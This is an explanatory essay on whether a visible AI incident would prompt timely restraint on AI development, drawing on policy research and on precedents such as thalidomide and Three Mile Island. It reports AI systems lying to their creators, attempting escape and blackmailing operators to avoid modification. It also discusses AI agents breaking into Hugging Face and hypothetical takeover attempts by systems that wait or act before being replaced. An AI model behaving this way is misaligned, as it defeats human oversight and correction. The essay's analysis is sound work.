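# Would an AI warning shot mobilize the public in time?

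## What a warning shot is and what it would have to achieve

In writing about AI safety, a warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could reveal a greater danger to come. The term is used in debates about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Some people who fear that outcome hope a visible incident would alarm the public early enough to bring about binding or voluntary limits on developing or releasing the most capable AI systems. Others expect such an incident to change little or to come too late. They disagree partly about politics and partly about the technology, but also because they use the term for different things.

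### Definitions by the event and by its effect

The reference entry *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the first use of the term in AI safety to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. He set the threshold at more than half of those who had been skeptical or dismissive. His example was an AI system about as clever as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets no further than North Korea before someone stops it.

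Under a definition of this kind, an incident that everyone ignores is not a warning shot, even if they should have learned a lot from it. The definition also makes warning shots rare. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics, and that by this standard there might never again be one for any existential risk. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that a series of smaller events that gradually convinced most skeptics would do just as well and was more likely.

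In the same exchange, the expected number of warning shots depended heavily on the definition. Kokotajlo thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could frighten people but still fail at a takeover, and he expected a system in that range to wait for a better chance. He gave a roughly 5% chance that a system would gamble on a bid for power anyway, get part of the way and fail. The commenter thought the range was narrow only if a warning shot required seizing a country, and much wider if killing many people, or scaring those who heard about it, was enough. He expected periodic scandals in which AI systems embezzled money or threatened their users.

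Other writers define the warning shot by the event. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. This includes loss of control, in which the system acts against its makers' and users' intentions, but excludes misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm. The forum's topic page combines the two approaches and is stricter than either, defining a warning shot as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by raising concern about later ones. The page uses the looser term "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that also creates common knowledge that the danger is real.

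Which events count as warning shots depends on whether we judge them by their harm or their effect, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, illustrates. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops. Yet AI Impacts lists it, along with mad cow disease, among the events behind a rise of more than ten percentage points in opposition to such crops in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but it produced no significant change in policy on risky virus research. AI Impacts did not study every case in depth, so its causal claims are tentative, but the mismatch between harm and response is clear.

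Defining a warning shot by its effect is a poor way to study whether one would mobilize anyone, because the definition assumes the answer. It is better to ask separately whether an incident could reveal a greater danger and whether people read it that way, since people have to infer the warning from the incident. Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a last defense, then also count as possible warning shots. As *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out, people can take a near miss as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was overblown.

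### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied this problem for decades without reference to AI. John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health care and transportation policy in the United States, observed that problems often need "a little push" before government attends to them. He called one source of that push a focusing event, a category that included disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes how he narrowed the category to rare events that happen at a definite time and place, cause or suggest harm, are concentrated on a particular community, and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention one will attract until afterwards, and he looked for their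 effects over the following two years. His earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often work to widen or contain the debate. Birkland is explicit, however, that an event does not guarantee a change in policy.

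Kingdon's other idea, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, is the policy window. He described three largely separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the national mood and who holds office. A window is the short period in which the three can join, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call an "often fleeting opportunity". It closes when the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, key people leave or no single proposal emerges. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them, and the proposal usually has to exist beforehand because attention tends to lurch elsewhere before officials can consider options from scratch. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and according to Birkland, many of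 its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years.

Kingdon's account explains how change happens better than it explains why change so often doesn't happen. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that many policy areas stay stable for long periods. It draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to explain that an established group may control both how people define an issue and who decides it. In that case, an event has to break the group's control as well as attract attention.

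### The chain from incident to restraint

For an AI incident to bring restraint in time, it has to happen, and people have to notice it, attribute it to AI, and read it as a sign of worse to come. Demand for restraint then has to rise, and governments or companies have to adopt a measure. The measure has to take effect before the point of no return, the moment after which no human response can prevent catastrophe, even if the harm has not yet happened.

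In August 2026, a group of writers who want to halt the development of more capable AI published eight criteria for a successful warning shot. The criteria fit the chain fairly closely.

| Link in the chain | Criterion | What the criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| The incident happens | Likely | The event is plausible on present knowledge |
| People notice it | Visceral; sudden | It makes an impression, and does so over a short enough time to create a shared moment |
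| They attribute it to AI | Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| They read it as a sign of worse | Unexpected | It falls well outside what they had thought plausible, so that they re-examine their beliefs |
| Demand for restraint rises | Backlash | It turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more of it |
| Someone adopts a measure | Response availability | A legitimate, well-formed policy already has well-placed advocates, and easier policies have visibly failed |
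| The measure works in time | Timely | The event comes before the chance of an effective response has gone |

Two of the criteria match their links less closely than the others. Surprise may make people think again without leading them to the conclusion that matters. A startling cyberattack could persuade the public that criminals have a dangerous new tool but leave it no more worried about systems that escape human control. The commenter who answered Kokotajlo argued similarly that if developers eliminate the obvious AI failures and only patient, treacherous behavior remains, the value of any warning "depends entirely on how much people are willing to generalize." Timeliness is also a weaker criterion than the link it matches, because it concerns the date of the incident, and legislators then need time to pass a law and regulators need time to make companies obey it.

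The work does not have to follow the order of the links. On Kingdon's account, people may have to develop the policy years before the incident that makes it politically possible.

### Pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure

The August 2026 group applied its criteria to three kinds of incident and found serious weaknesses in each. A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and the group considers it plausible because current systems already allow more people to work on dangerous pathogens. But AI's role could be hard to prove. Scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza originated, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of it. An AI company's records might reveal the culprit, but a careful attacker would split the work among several accounts or choose a model that nobody monitors. A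 public backlash against AI is also doubtful, because AI would probably help with the medical response and governments would have a reason to adopt more of it. A severe outbreak could even use up the time left for governing AI, by overwhelming officials while development continued at nearly the same pace.

Military uses of AI make poor warning shots because they arrive gradually and because armies want them. The Maven Smart System, which helps the US military find targets by running sensor data through AI models, has been in development since 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. The public sees little of this work, and those who do see it mainly see a military advantage. Armed robots make far more alarming footage, but the press treats robot assaults as defense-industry news, even though Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned platforms in April 2026. Ukraine's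 General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, which is an argument for buying more. If robots one day suppressed a crowd in a wealthy democracy, people might blame the police or the manufacturer and never think of the companies that develop the most capable AI. A sudden leap in drone software that let one upgraded drone beat ten older ones might well shake national security officials, but they would most likely respond by investing in the technology.

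Attacks on infrastructure would make somewhat better warning shots. They have happened repeatedly without AI, and the group considers it practically certain that the next attackers will use AI. Such an attack is easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic is, because automated attacks leave signs such as inhumanly fast changes to code, and the company that runs the model may report the misuse itself. Whether the public feels an attack depends less on its sophistication than on whether it disrupts daily life. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack left little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, did no physical damage, but it caused shortages and panic buying and led the White House to get involved.

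Such attacks may be weak warning shots because they might neither surprise the public nor turn it against AI. Experts have warned of them for years, and a slow increase in their number might never include one event that everyone notices. Angry people could demand AI-assisted defense, or blame a hostile state if one were behind the attack. The group accepts that severe and continuing disruption might wear down the public's faith in AI defenses. Overall, it concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

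These are judgments about hypothetical events by people who already wanted a halt, and the choice of cases affects the result. All three cases involve misuse or deliberate military use. The group left for later work the case Kokotajlo had in mind, in which an AI system slips out of human control. That kind of incident could be attributed to AI more directly and would be closer to the larger danger. The group also did not grade response availability, because it depends more on what advocates have prepared than on the kind of incident.

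### An illustration with invented numbers

Even if each link in the chain is likely to hold, the whole chain may be unlikely to. Suppose an incident has happened and people have noticed it. Five links remain. People must attribute the incident to AI, see it as a sign of worse to come, and demand restraint, and then a measure must be adopted and take effect in time. As an illustration, not an estimate, give each link a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each, it is about 59%.

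A single weak link can make the whole chain unlikely to hold. If four links each have a 90% chance of holding and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chain holds only about 13% of the time. A more vivid incident would help little if the weak link were the lack of any proposal ready for a vote.

The hope that some incident will eventually be enough depends on having several chances. If five independent incidents each have a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

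The incidents are probably not independent, however, because they would face much the same legislature, companies and public. If the first failed because officials saw AI as a race they had to win, the second will probably run into the same belief. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of being receptive, in which case each incident has a 34% chance of success, and a 50% chance of being unreceptive, in which case every incident fails. The average chance for a single incident is still 17%, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds drops from about 60% to about 44%. In the extreme case, where either all five succeed or all five fail, that chance is only 17%.

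One incident can also change how people respond to the next. Birkland notes that in Kingdon's interviews with transportation experts, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after two aircraft had collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago in 1979. A second disaster can suggest a trend when the first alone might have passed for a fluke. But repetition may also dull alarm, which would make each later incident less likely to succeed as a warning shot.

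## The case that a visible incident would bring restraint

Many people who fear advanced AI hope for a warning shot. They expect it to make governments respond in some way, though not necessarily wisely, and they doubt that forecasts alone can do so. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a critic of this hope recalls hearing "we just have to hope for warning shots" from allies more often than she can count. She compares it to the saying that regulation is written in blood.

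### Forecasts and events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long known the arguments that something like this would happen, but he called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He said OpenAI had paused training and that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

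The blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* treats Altman's surprise as typical, arguing that most people will not accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. It describes this as depressing but also "a cause for optimism", because people will start paying attention once the problem starts. However, it adds that only weaker systems can provide such warnings, because a superintelligent system would understand how people react to them and avoid giving any.

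Altman's reaction is some evidence that an event can move someone whom years of argument had not. It is weak evidence about the public, since he runs the company responsible and knew far more about the incident than most voters will. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter after the incident, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. But several organizations had been working toward a statement of that kind for some time, so the incident doesn't fully explain the letter.

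Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of one leading AI company has privately predicted that governments will not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive considers such a disaster the best case. He fears that governments will instead stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe will follow. Russell told the same story to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. He has not named the executive, and the prediction is only a guess about politics. It carries some weight because the heads of AI companies have issued many of the warnings about extinction and have seen how governments received them.

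### Weaker systems and clumsy failures

Early writers on AI risk often assumed that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so nobody would see a warning. Some now think that the way companies develop AI makes this less likely. Companies retrain and replace their models frequently, so a system that expected its successor to have different goals would have a reason to act before it was ready. Current systems are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities or misunderstand an obstacle, and fail where people could see it. A slow takeoff, in which AI took years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would leave more time for such failures.

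This partly answers Kokotajlo, who expected a system capable of frightening people to wait for a better chance. A system that its developers are about to replace may not get one. But the argument is only a reason to think incidents are more likely. It doesn't show that any of them would be big enough for the public to notice.

### Officials who are themselves in danger

Another argument is that AI could threaten politicians' own lives, unlike most earlier hazards. Politicians could usually ignore those hazards until public anger forced them to act, because they weren't clearly at risk themselves. If a single AI incident could kill everyone, politicians are as exposed as anybody else, and once they realize this they should treat the danger like a possible war with a rival power. Proponents cite nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognized before anyone had detonated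 one.

People usually make this argument to show that restraint doesn't require a disaster. It also applies to warning shots, because a fairly minor incident might be enough to move officials who had a personal reason to care about the next one. But they would have to believe that the next one could kill them, and a small incident may not convince them of that. The nuclear comparison also gives only limited reason to expect that frightened officials would agree on restraint. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details.

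### A disaster with a company to blame

The best-known argument about blame comes from lc, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), lc replied to people who expected an AI disaster to change as little as Covid-19 had. lc argued that a natural disaster leaves the public with only "boring institutional failures" to be angry about, whereas an industrial accident gives it a scapegoat. Google and Facebook were already unpopular. If the press could blame a large technology company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research and perhaps of much of venture capital.

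lc expected the blame to spread from one laboratory to the whole field. Officials would impose heavy burdens on any new organization that seemed to want to build something similar, whether or not it shared the fault that caused the disaster. lc did not expect this response to be intelligent, and modeled it on the American reaction to the September 11 attacks, which included a war in the wrong country but also a new government department and much larger budgets for the intelligence agencies.

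In the comments, lc described how such a disaster might happen. A large company releases an AI agent that is fairly good at war games but incapable of creative research. Customers install it in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of these agents turns on people and kills many of them. Everyone knows who sold the product, so politicians compete to condemn the company, which closes its AI research at the very least. Congress then passes laws that lobbyists helped to write and creates an oversight body. lc thought the restrictions on AI companies would range in strictness from something like the approval process for new drugs to something like the obstacles to building a new kind of nuclear reactor.

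lc's own expectations were more modest than the title suggests. The post says that an accident of this kind is unlikely, because an AI system influential enough to cause one would probably be able to kill everyone. When another commenter asked how much a crackdown would slow research, lc expected it to delay advanced AI "a little". Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk and was among the first to reply, objected that the title was too confident, since a disaster might plausibly speed up AI development instead.

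A disaster can lead customers and investors to abandon a technology, even without new regulation. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, has warned that AI could suffer the same fate as the airship after the *Hindenburg* crashed in 1937. As Landymore reports in *Futurism*, Wooldridge said the crash destroyed global interest in airships and left them "a dead technology". He was warning the industry, but someone who wants AI development to slow down could take the comparison as encouragement.

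### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The drug approval process that lc offered as a model owes much of its present form to the thalidomide disaster, which mostly happened in other countries. Thalidomide was a sedative first sold in West Germany, and by the late 1950s companies were marketing it in 46 countries. Many doctors recommended it for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects, including missing and shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies.

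The United States escaped most of this because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, however, the company seeking approval had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in what counted as clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having babies with deformities.

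Congress already had a drug bill before it. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but he was then concerned with high prices and misleading advertising, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. His bill stalled. The news site Capital & Main blames industry lobbying, and *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, records that the original version never had enough support in the Senate.

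The disaster abroad wasn't enough to rescue the bill. A German pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, had announced his suspicions about thalidomide in November 1961, and many countries had banned the drug by March 1962. Yet Kefauver believed that his bill was still losing momentum that summer. To revive it, he alerted the press to the drug's effects in July. On July 15 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about how Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market.

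The bill then moved quickly. On August 3 President Kennedy sent the Senate Judiciary Committee amendments to strengthen it, which his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962) called essential to protect consumers. The committee reported on additional amendments on August 21. Both houses passed the bill unanimously in early October, and Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records the House's final vote as 347 to 0. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post*'s story.

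The law, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. The law also required regular factory inspections and informed consent from people in drug trials.

There is good evidence that the bill passed because of thalidomide. According to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no legislation without the tragedy. Time's *Medicine* (1962), written the week after the signing, credits the national shock over the drug rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. It is also hard to explain otherwise why a bill that could not get through the Senate was followed by one that nobody in either house opposed.

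But the shock changed what was in the bill. Congress removed most of Kefauver's measures on prices, which had been his main purpose, and the FDA drafted new provisions to prevent another thalidomide. *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962), an August article in The Nation, called the coming bill only a shadow of what Kefauver had wanted. An AI bill prepared in advance could change in the same way. If the incident involved a cyberattack, for example, legislators might keep the sections on cybersecurity and drop those on systems that escape human control.

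The case is also weaker evidence than it seems that a small disaster is enough to bring restraint. In 1962 Americans learned about the 17 births in their own country, but also about thousands of children in other countries with the same injuries, and the cause was already known there. An AI incident with 17 victims and no larger disaster elsewhere would not be comparable.

The fall in drug approvals after the law should interest anyone who wants AI development to slow down. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs with a single new active ingredient each year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after, a drop of about two-thirds. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop the law caused, although critics at the time complained that it was holding back new drugs. If the law caused even half of the drop, one product's failure slowed a whole industry, including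 companies that had nothing to do with thalidomide.

### Three Mile Island

lc's main precedent was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive gas and iodine. AI Impacts classes the harm as too small to measure, and as lc notes, the accident did not conclusively kill anyone. Yet for decades afterwards nobody began building a new nuclear power plant in the United States.

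lc explains this by what the experts had said beforehand. Activists had argued for years that nuclear power was unsafe. Nuclear scientists had replied that the activists were amateurs who had been watching too much television, and that a meltdown was impossible. Then one happened. On lc's account, the activists used it to win regulations so burdensome that new plants no longer made economic sense, even when the technology improved. An accident can do a lot of political damage with little physical harm if it proves that the people in charge were wrong.

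This leaves out what was happening before 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, safety rules were already getting stricter, and utilities had already canceled many planned plants. AI Impacts, which cites a 2013 article by Hultman and Koomey on the accident's role in the industry's decline, says only that the accident reinforced a tightening of regulation that was already under way. Neither lc nor AI Impacts gives figures that separate the accident's effect on public opinion or reactor orders from the earlier trend. The accident may have prevented a recovery, since a utility considering a new plant would have faced stricter rules and a more suspicious public, but that is a much smaller claim than lc's.

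Commenters on lc's post suggested other reasons why nuclear power was easy to restrain. The United States could prevent meltdowns on its own soil without anyone else's cooperation. Restrictions on new plants were easier to pass than a program that needed public money, because voters never saw the economic growth that the restrictions prevented. A large anti-nuclear movement already existed, and the problem looked solvable. lc accepted that these factors together explained the outcome better than the original post had.

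Some of these advantages carry over to AI better than others. Limits on AI companies would also slow growth, and nobody would see the loss directly, at least at first. But a country can't protect itself from a dangerous AI system by regulating only its own companies, because a system developed abroad could do just as much harm. Another commenter pointed out that the public's fear of nuclear technology had been largely about weapons, and that military programs had mostly escaped the restrictions. The equivalent for AI would be a law that kept ordinary people from buying powerful computer chips while the leading laboratories carried on.

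Broken reassurance may also be a weaker factor for AI. Nuclear scientists had called a meltdown impossible, whereas the heads of several AI companies openly say that their technology could kill everyone. An incident would therefore humiliate them less, and could even confirm their warnings and give them more influence over any resulting law. On the other hand, regulators would not have to spend years arguing with the industry about whether the danger was real.

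### Other disasters that led to rules

Besides thalidomide and Three Mile Island, AI Impacts lists several other events that preceded a law or treaty by only a year or two.

| Event | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study, revealed 1972 | Researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades | National Research Act of 1974, which led to ethics boards for federally funded research on people |
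| Ozone hole, 1985 | Measurements linked thinning ozone over Antarctica to industrial chemicals called CFCs | Montreal Protocol of 1987, a global treaty to phase the chemicals out |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 people died within three months, and a disputed estimate puts later cancer deaths at about 9,000 | A 1987 referendum that led Italy to close all its nuclear power plants |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | A tanker spilled 10 million gallons of oil in Alaska | Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers |

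The ozone hole is perhaps the most encouraging of these cases for people who worry about AI. Scientists predicted the damage, measurements confirmed it, and within two years governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out, without waiting for sudden mass deaths. The treaty also shows that a warning can bring international restraint, which thalidomide and Three Mile Island do not.

However, AI Impacts collected events that activists had used to win support for new policies, so its list can't be used to estimate how often disasters have this effect. AI Impacts also lists the influence of extreme weather on climate policy as unclear, even though there have been many such events and activists have tried hard to use them.

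### What survives of the hopeful reading

A commenter on lc's post agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but worried that a small one would not, and that small ones were more likely. The precedents answer this common doubt by showing that the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether regulation follows. Three Mile Island caused no identifiable deaths and still strengthened the case for regulation. In 1962 a senator and a newspaper turned the thalidomide scandal, which was already months old, into a unanimous vote.

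The precedents don't support the idea that an incident can create restraint from nothing. In 1962 there was a bill, a senator who had worked on the subject for three years, and an agency that could draft the missing provisions in weeks. In 1979 there was a regulator, a protest movement and an industry already in trouble. Bensinger reached a similar view about AI, though he didn't discuss either case in detail. He wrote that if a warning shot ever moved the world from failure to success, he would expect that to be because the world was "already very close" to success.

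Bensinger meant this as a reason for pessimism, and lc agreed with him that governments would not handle so difficult a problem well. But it leaves room for practical hope, because Kefauver's bill was close to passing only in the sense that a text existed and someone was ready to push it. By every other measure it was failing, and an observer in June 1962 would probably have expected it to fail. So it can be hard to tell beforehand whether a country is close enough for an incident to matter.

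Even a strong law has to be enforceable, and the comparison with nuclear power may give some reason for hope. One of lc's commenters argued that if anyone could build a dangerous AI system at home on a ten-year-old laptop, a ban would work no better than bans on strong encryption, which teenagers now use every day in messaging apps. But if such a system needs specialized hardware that only very large corporations can afford, regulation could be surprisingly effective, as it has been with reactors. Developing the most capable systems currently takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so regulating them would be much more like regulating reactors than banning encryption.

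## The case that it would change little

The best-known skeptics about warning shots are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a halt to the development of the most capable AI. But they don't expect an incident to do much to bring that about.

Skeptics argue that a clear incident may never happen, that people may ignore one that does, and that if people do respond, their measures may not address the danger. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can reject any one of them and still accept the others.

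### Why no sign might be clear enough

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the response rate fell to 10%.

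Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people who appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it makes the danger common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will arrive without any equivalent of a fire alarm.

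One reason is that even inventors often fail to foresee their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Another reason is that people can always reinterpret an impressive result. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects that people could argue this way about every sign short of AGI itself.

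The essay is about signs that AGI is near, so it supports the claim about harmful incidents only by analogy. The analogy works best for ambiguous incidents, where people would look to one another before deciding how worried to be. It works less well for an event that kills many people, which people would find alarming without checking how others react. One of the essay's predictions also looks wrong so far. Yudkowsky expected that, right up to the last step before AGI, the heads of major AI research groups would still mock the fear that AI could destroy all life. Several of them now say publicly that it might, which should make other people less afraid of looking foolish for worrying about AI.

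In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that harm doesn't grow in proportion to ability, so an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, systems too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unambiguously alarming, and a superintelligent system would not make the clumsy mistake that lets people stop it in time. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues, however, that systems with uneven abilities may fail in public well before then. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this possibility, answering the question in their title with "Maybe."

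### Warnings that people see and ignore

According to the supplement, people around 2010 sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI system lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025, researchers had reported both. In laboratory tests, AI systems had also tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug."

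They think this happened partly because the behavior appeared in the least worrying way possible. The systems tried to escape only in a small fraction of runs and only in contrived scenarios, and they might have been playing a role. Developers also had a motive to play down the results, even to themselves, so experts were unlikely to agree on what any one result meant.

This is good evidence that laboratory findings don't mobilize the public, but weaker evidence about incidents outside the laboratory. Most people never heard of these experiments, so they could not have shrugged them off. The supplement also predates the Hugging Face break-in by almost a year. Altman's reaction to that incident, and the AI company employees' open letter after it, suggest that "shrug" no longer describes the industry's response.

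Yudkowsky has a more general reason to expect inaction, which he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. He argues that this country will not fix the system after thieves reveal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have set it up. On his view, we can hope that people will respond sensibly to a shock only if they are already doing most things right.

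NASA is the supplement's example of people who were doing most things right. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could identify the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, by contrast, the company usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. On this view the AI industry could not learn much from a disaster even if it wanted to.

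Yudkowsky's law is hard to test, because after any successful reform one can say that the system must have been close to working. The United States in 1962 is a difficult case for it. A drug bill had stalled before the thalidomide scandal revived it, although one could reply that the country already had a drafted bill and a cautious drug regulator. The case suggests that a single shock can sometimes correct a failure that looked stuck. The law is more persuasive when applied to AI companies' technical understanding of their systems, which a shock can't supply overnight, than to a legislature that only has to vote.

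### A response aimed at the wrong danger

The third claim applies even if the public cares. If superintelligent systems don't give warning shots, any disaster that serves as one will come from a much weaker system, and people may draw conclusions that apply only to weaker systems. In the supplement's example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might say that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the companies might say that it was fooled because it was too stupid, and that the solution is smarter AI.

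Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in 2017. He didn't rule out a general panic about AI, perhaps set off by a Hollywood movie, but he expected it to focus on relatively trivial risks and have little to do with how close the danger was.

The supplement describes one way a misdirected response could still help. Like lc, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Both sides therefore expect a disaster to empower whoever is ready to use it, and they differ mainly over whether advocates of restraint will be ready.

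### Covid-19 as a practice run

Soares's main evidence is Covid-19. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls advising people in the effective altruism movement in early 2021 to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, because this was "a practice-run for AI." His test was whether the world could agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts. If it couldn't do that after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he argued, it wouldn't coordinate on AI.

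He considered the biological problem far easier than the AI one. Governments often fund the laboratories, so they could simply stop, and he thought the only people with much interest in continuing were about half a dozen researchers who found the work cool. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022, he wrote, he and others had achieved "approximately nothing." The research continued, and governments were not seriously funding helpful measures such as vaccine production capacity.

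Governments did respond to the pandemic itself. In March 2020, about two weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) first called the outbreak a pandemic, the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, with no votes against it in the Senate. Governments around the world closed schools, businesses and borders. By the end of that year, the United Kingdom and the United States had authorized vaccines against a virus that had been unknown a year earlier.

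Preparing for the next pandemic went much more slowly. According to a commenter on Soares's post, President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, less than 2% of the cost of the CARES Act, but lost it as the plan shrank into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The commenter thought supporters of preparedness had enough influence to get the money into the plan, but not enough to protect it from competing interests. There had also been little effort to build public support. Another commenter said Congress seemed to be approving or discussing smaller sums, perhaps $0.5 billion or $2 billion, and thought even this would be a significant win.

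The rules on risky research also moved slowly, partly because of the pandemic. An American advisory board had begun reviewing the government's policy before the outbreak, then suspended the work for about two years. Meanwhile the subject became partisan. Evans and Muldoon (2021) describe a heated congressional hearing in July 2021 at which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, accused Anthony Fauci, the country's senior infectious disease official, of financing gain-of-function research in China. In August 2022 a Senate subcommittee was still examining what the pandemic had taught the country and what to do next, in a hearing titled *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*.

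In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. This was a substantial restriction, so "approximately nothing" no longer fairly describes the American response. It also complicates the supplement's suggestion that politicization may have left the world less able to deal with the problem. Politicization probably made agreement between the parties harder, but it also gave one party a reason to act when it took power. Still, the order came five years after the pandemic began and doesn't bind other countries. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, with almost no international coordination.

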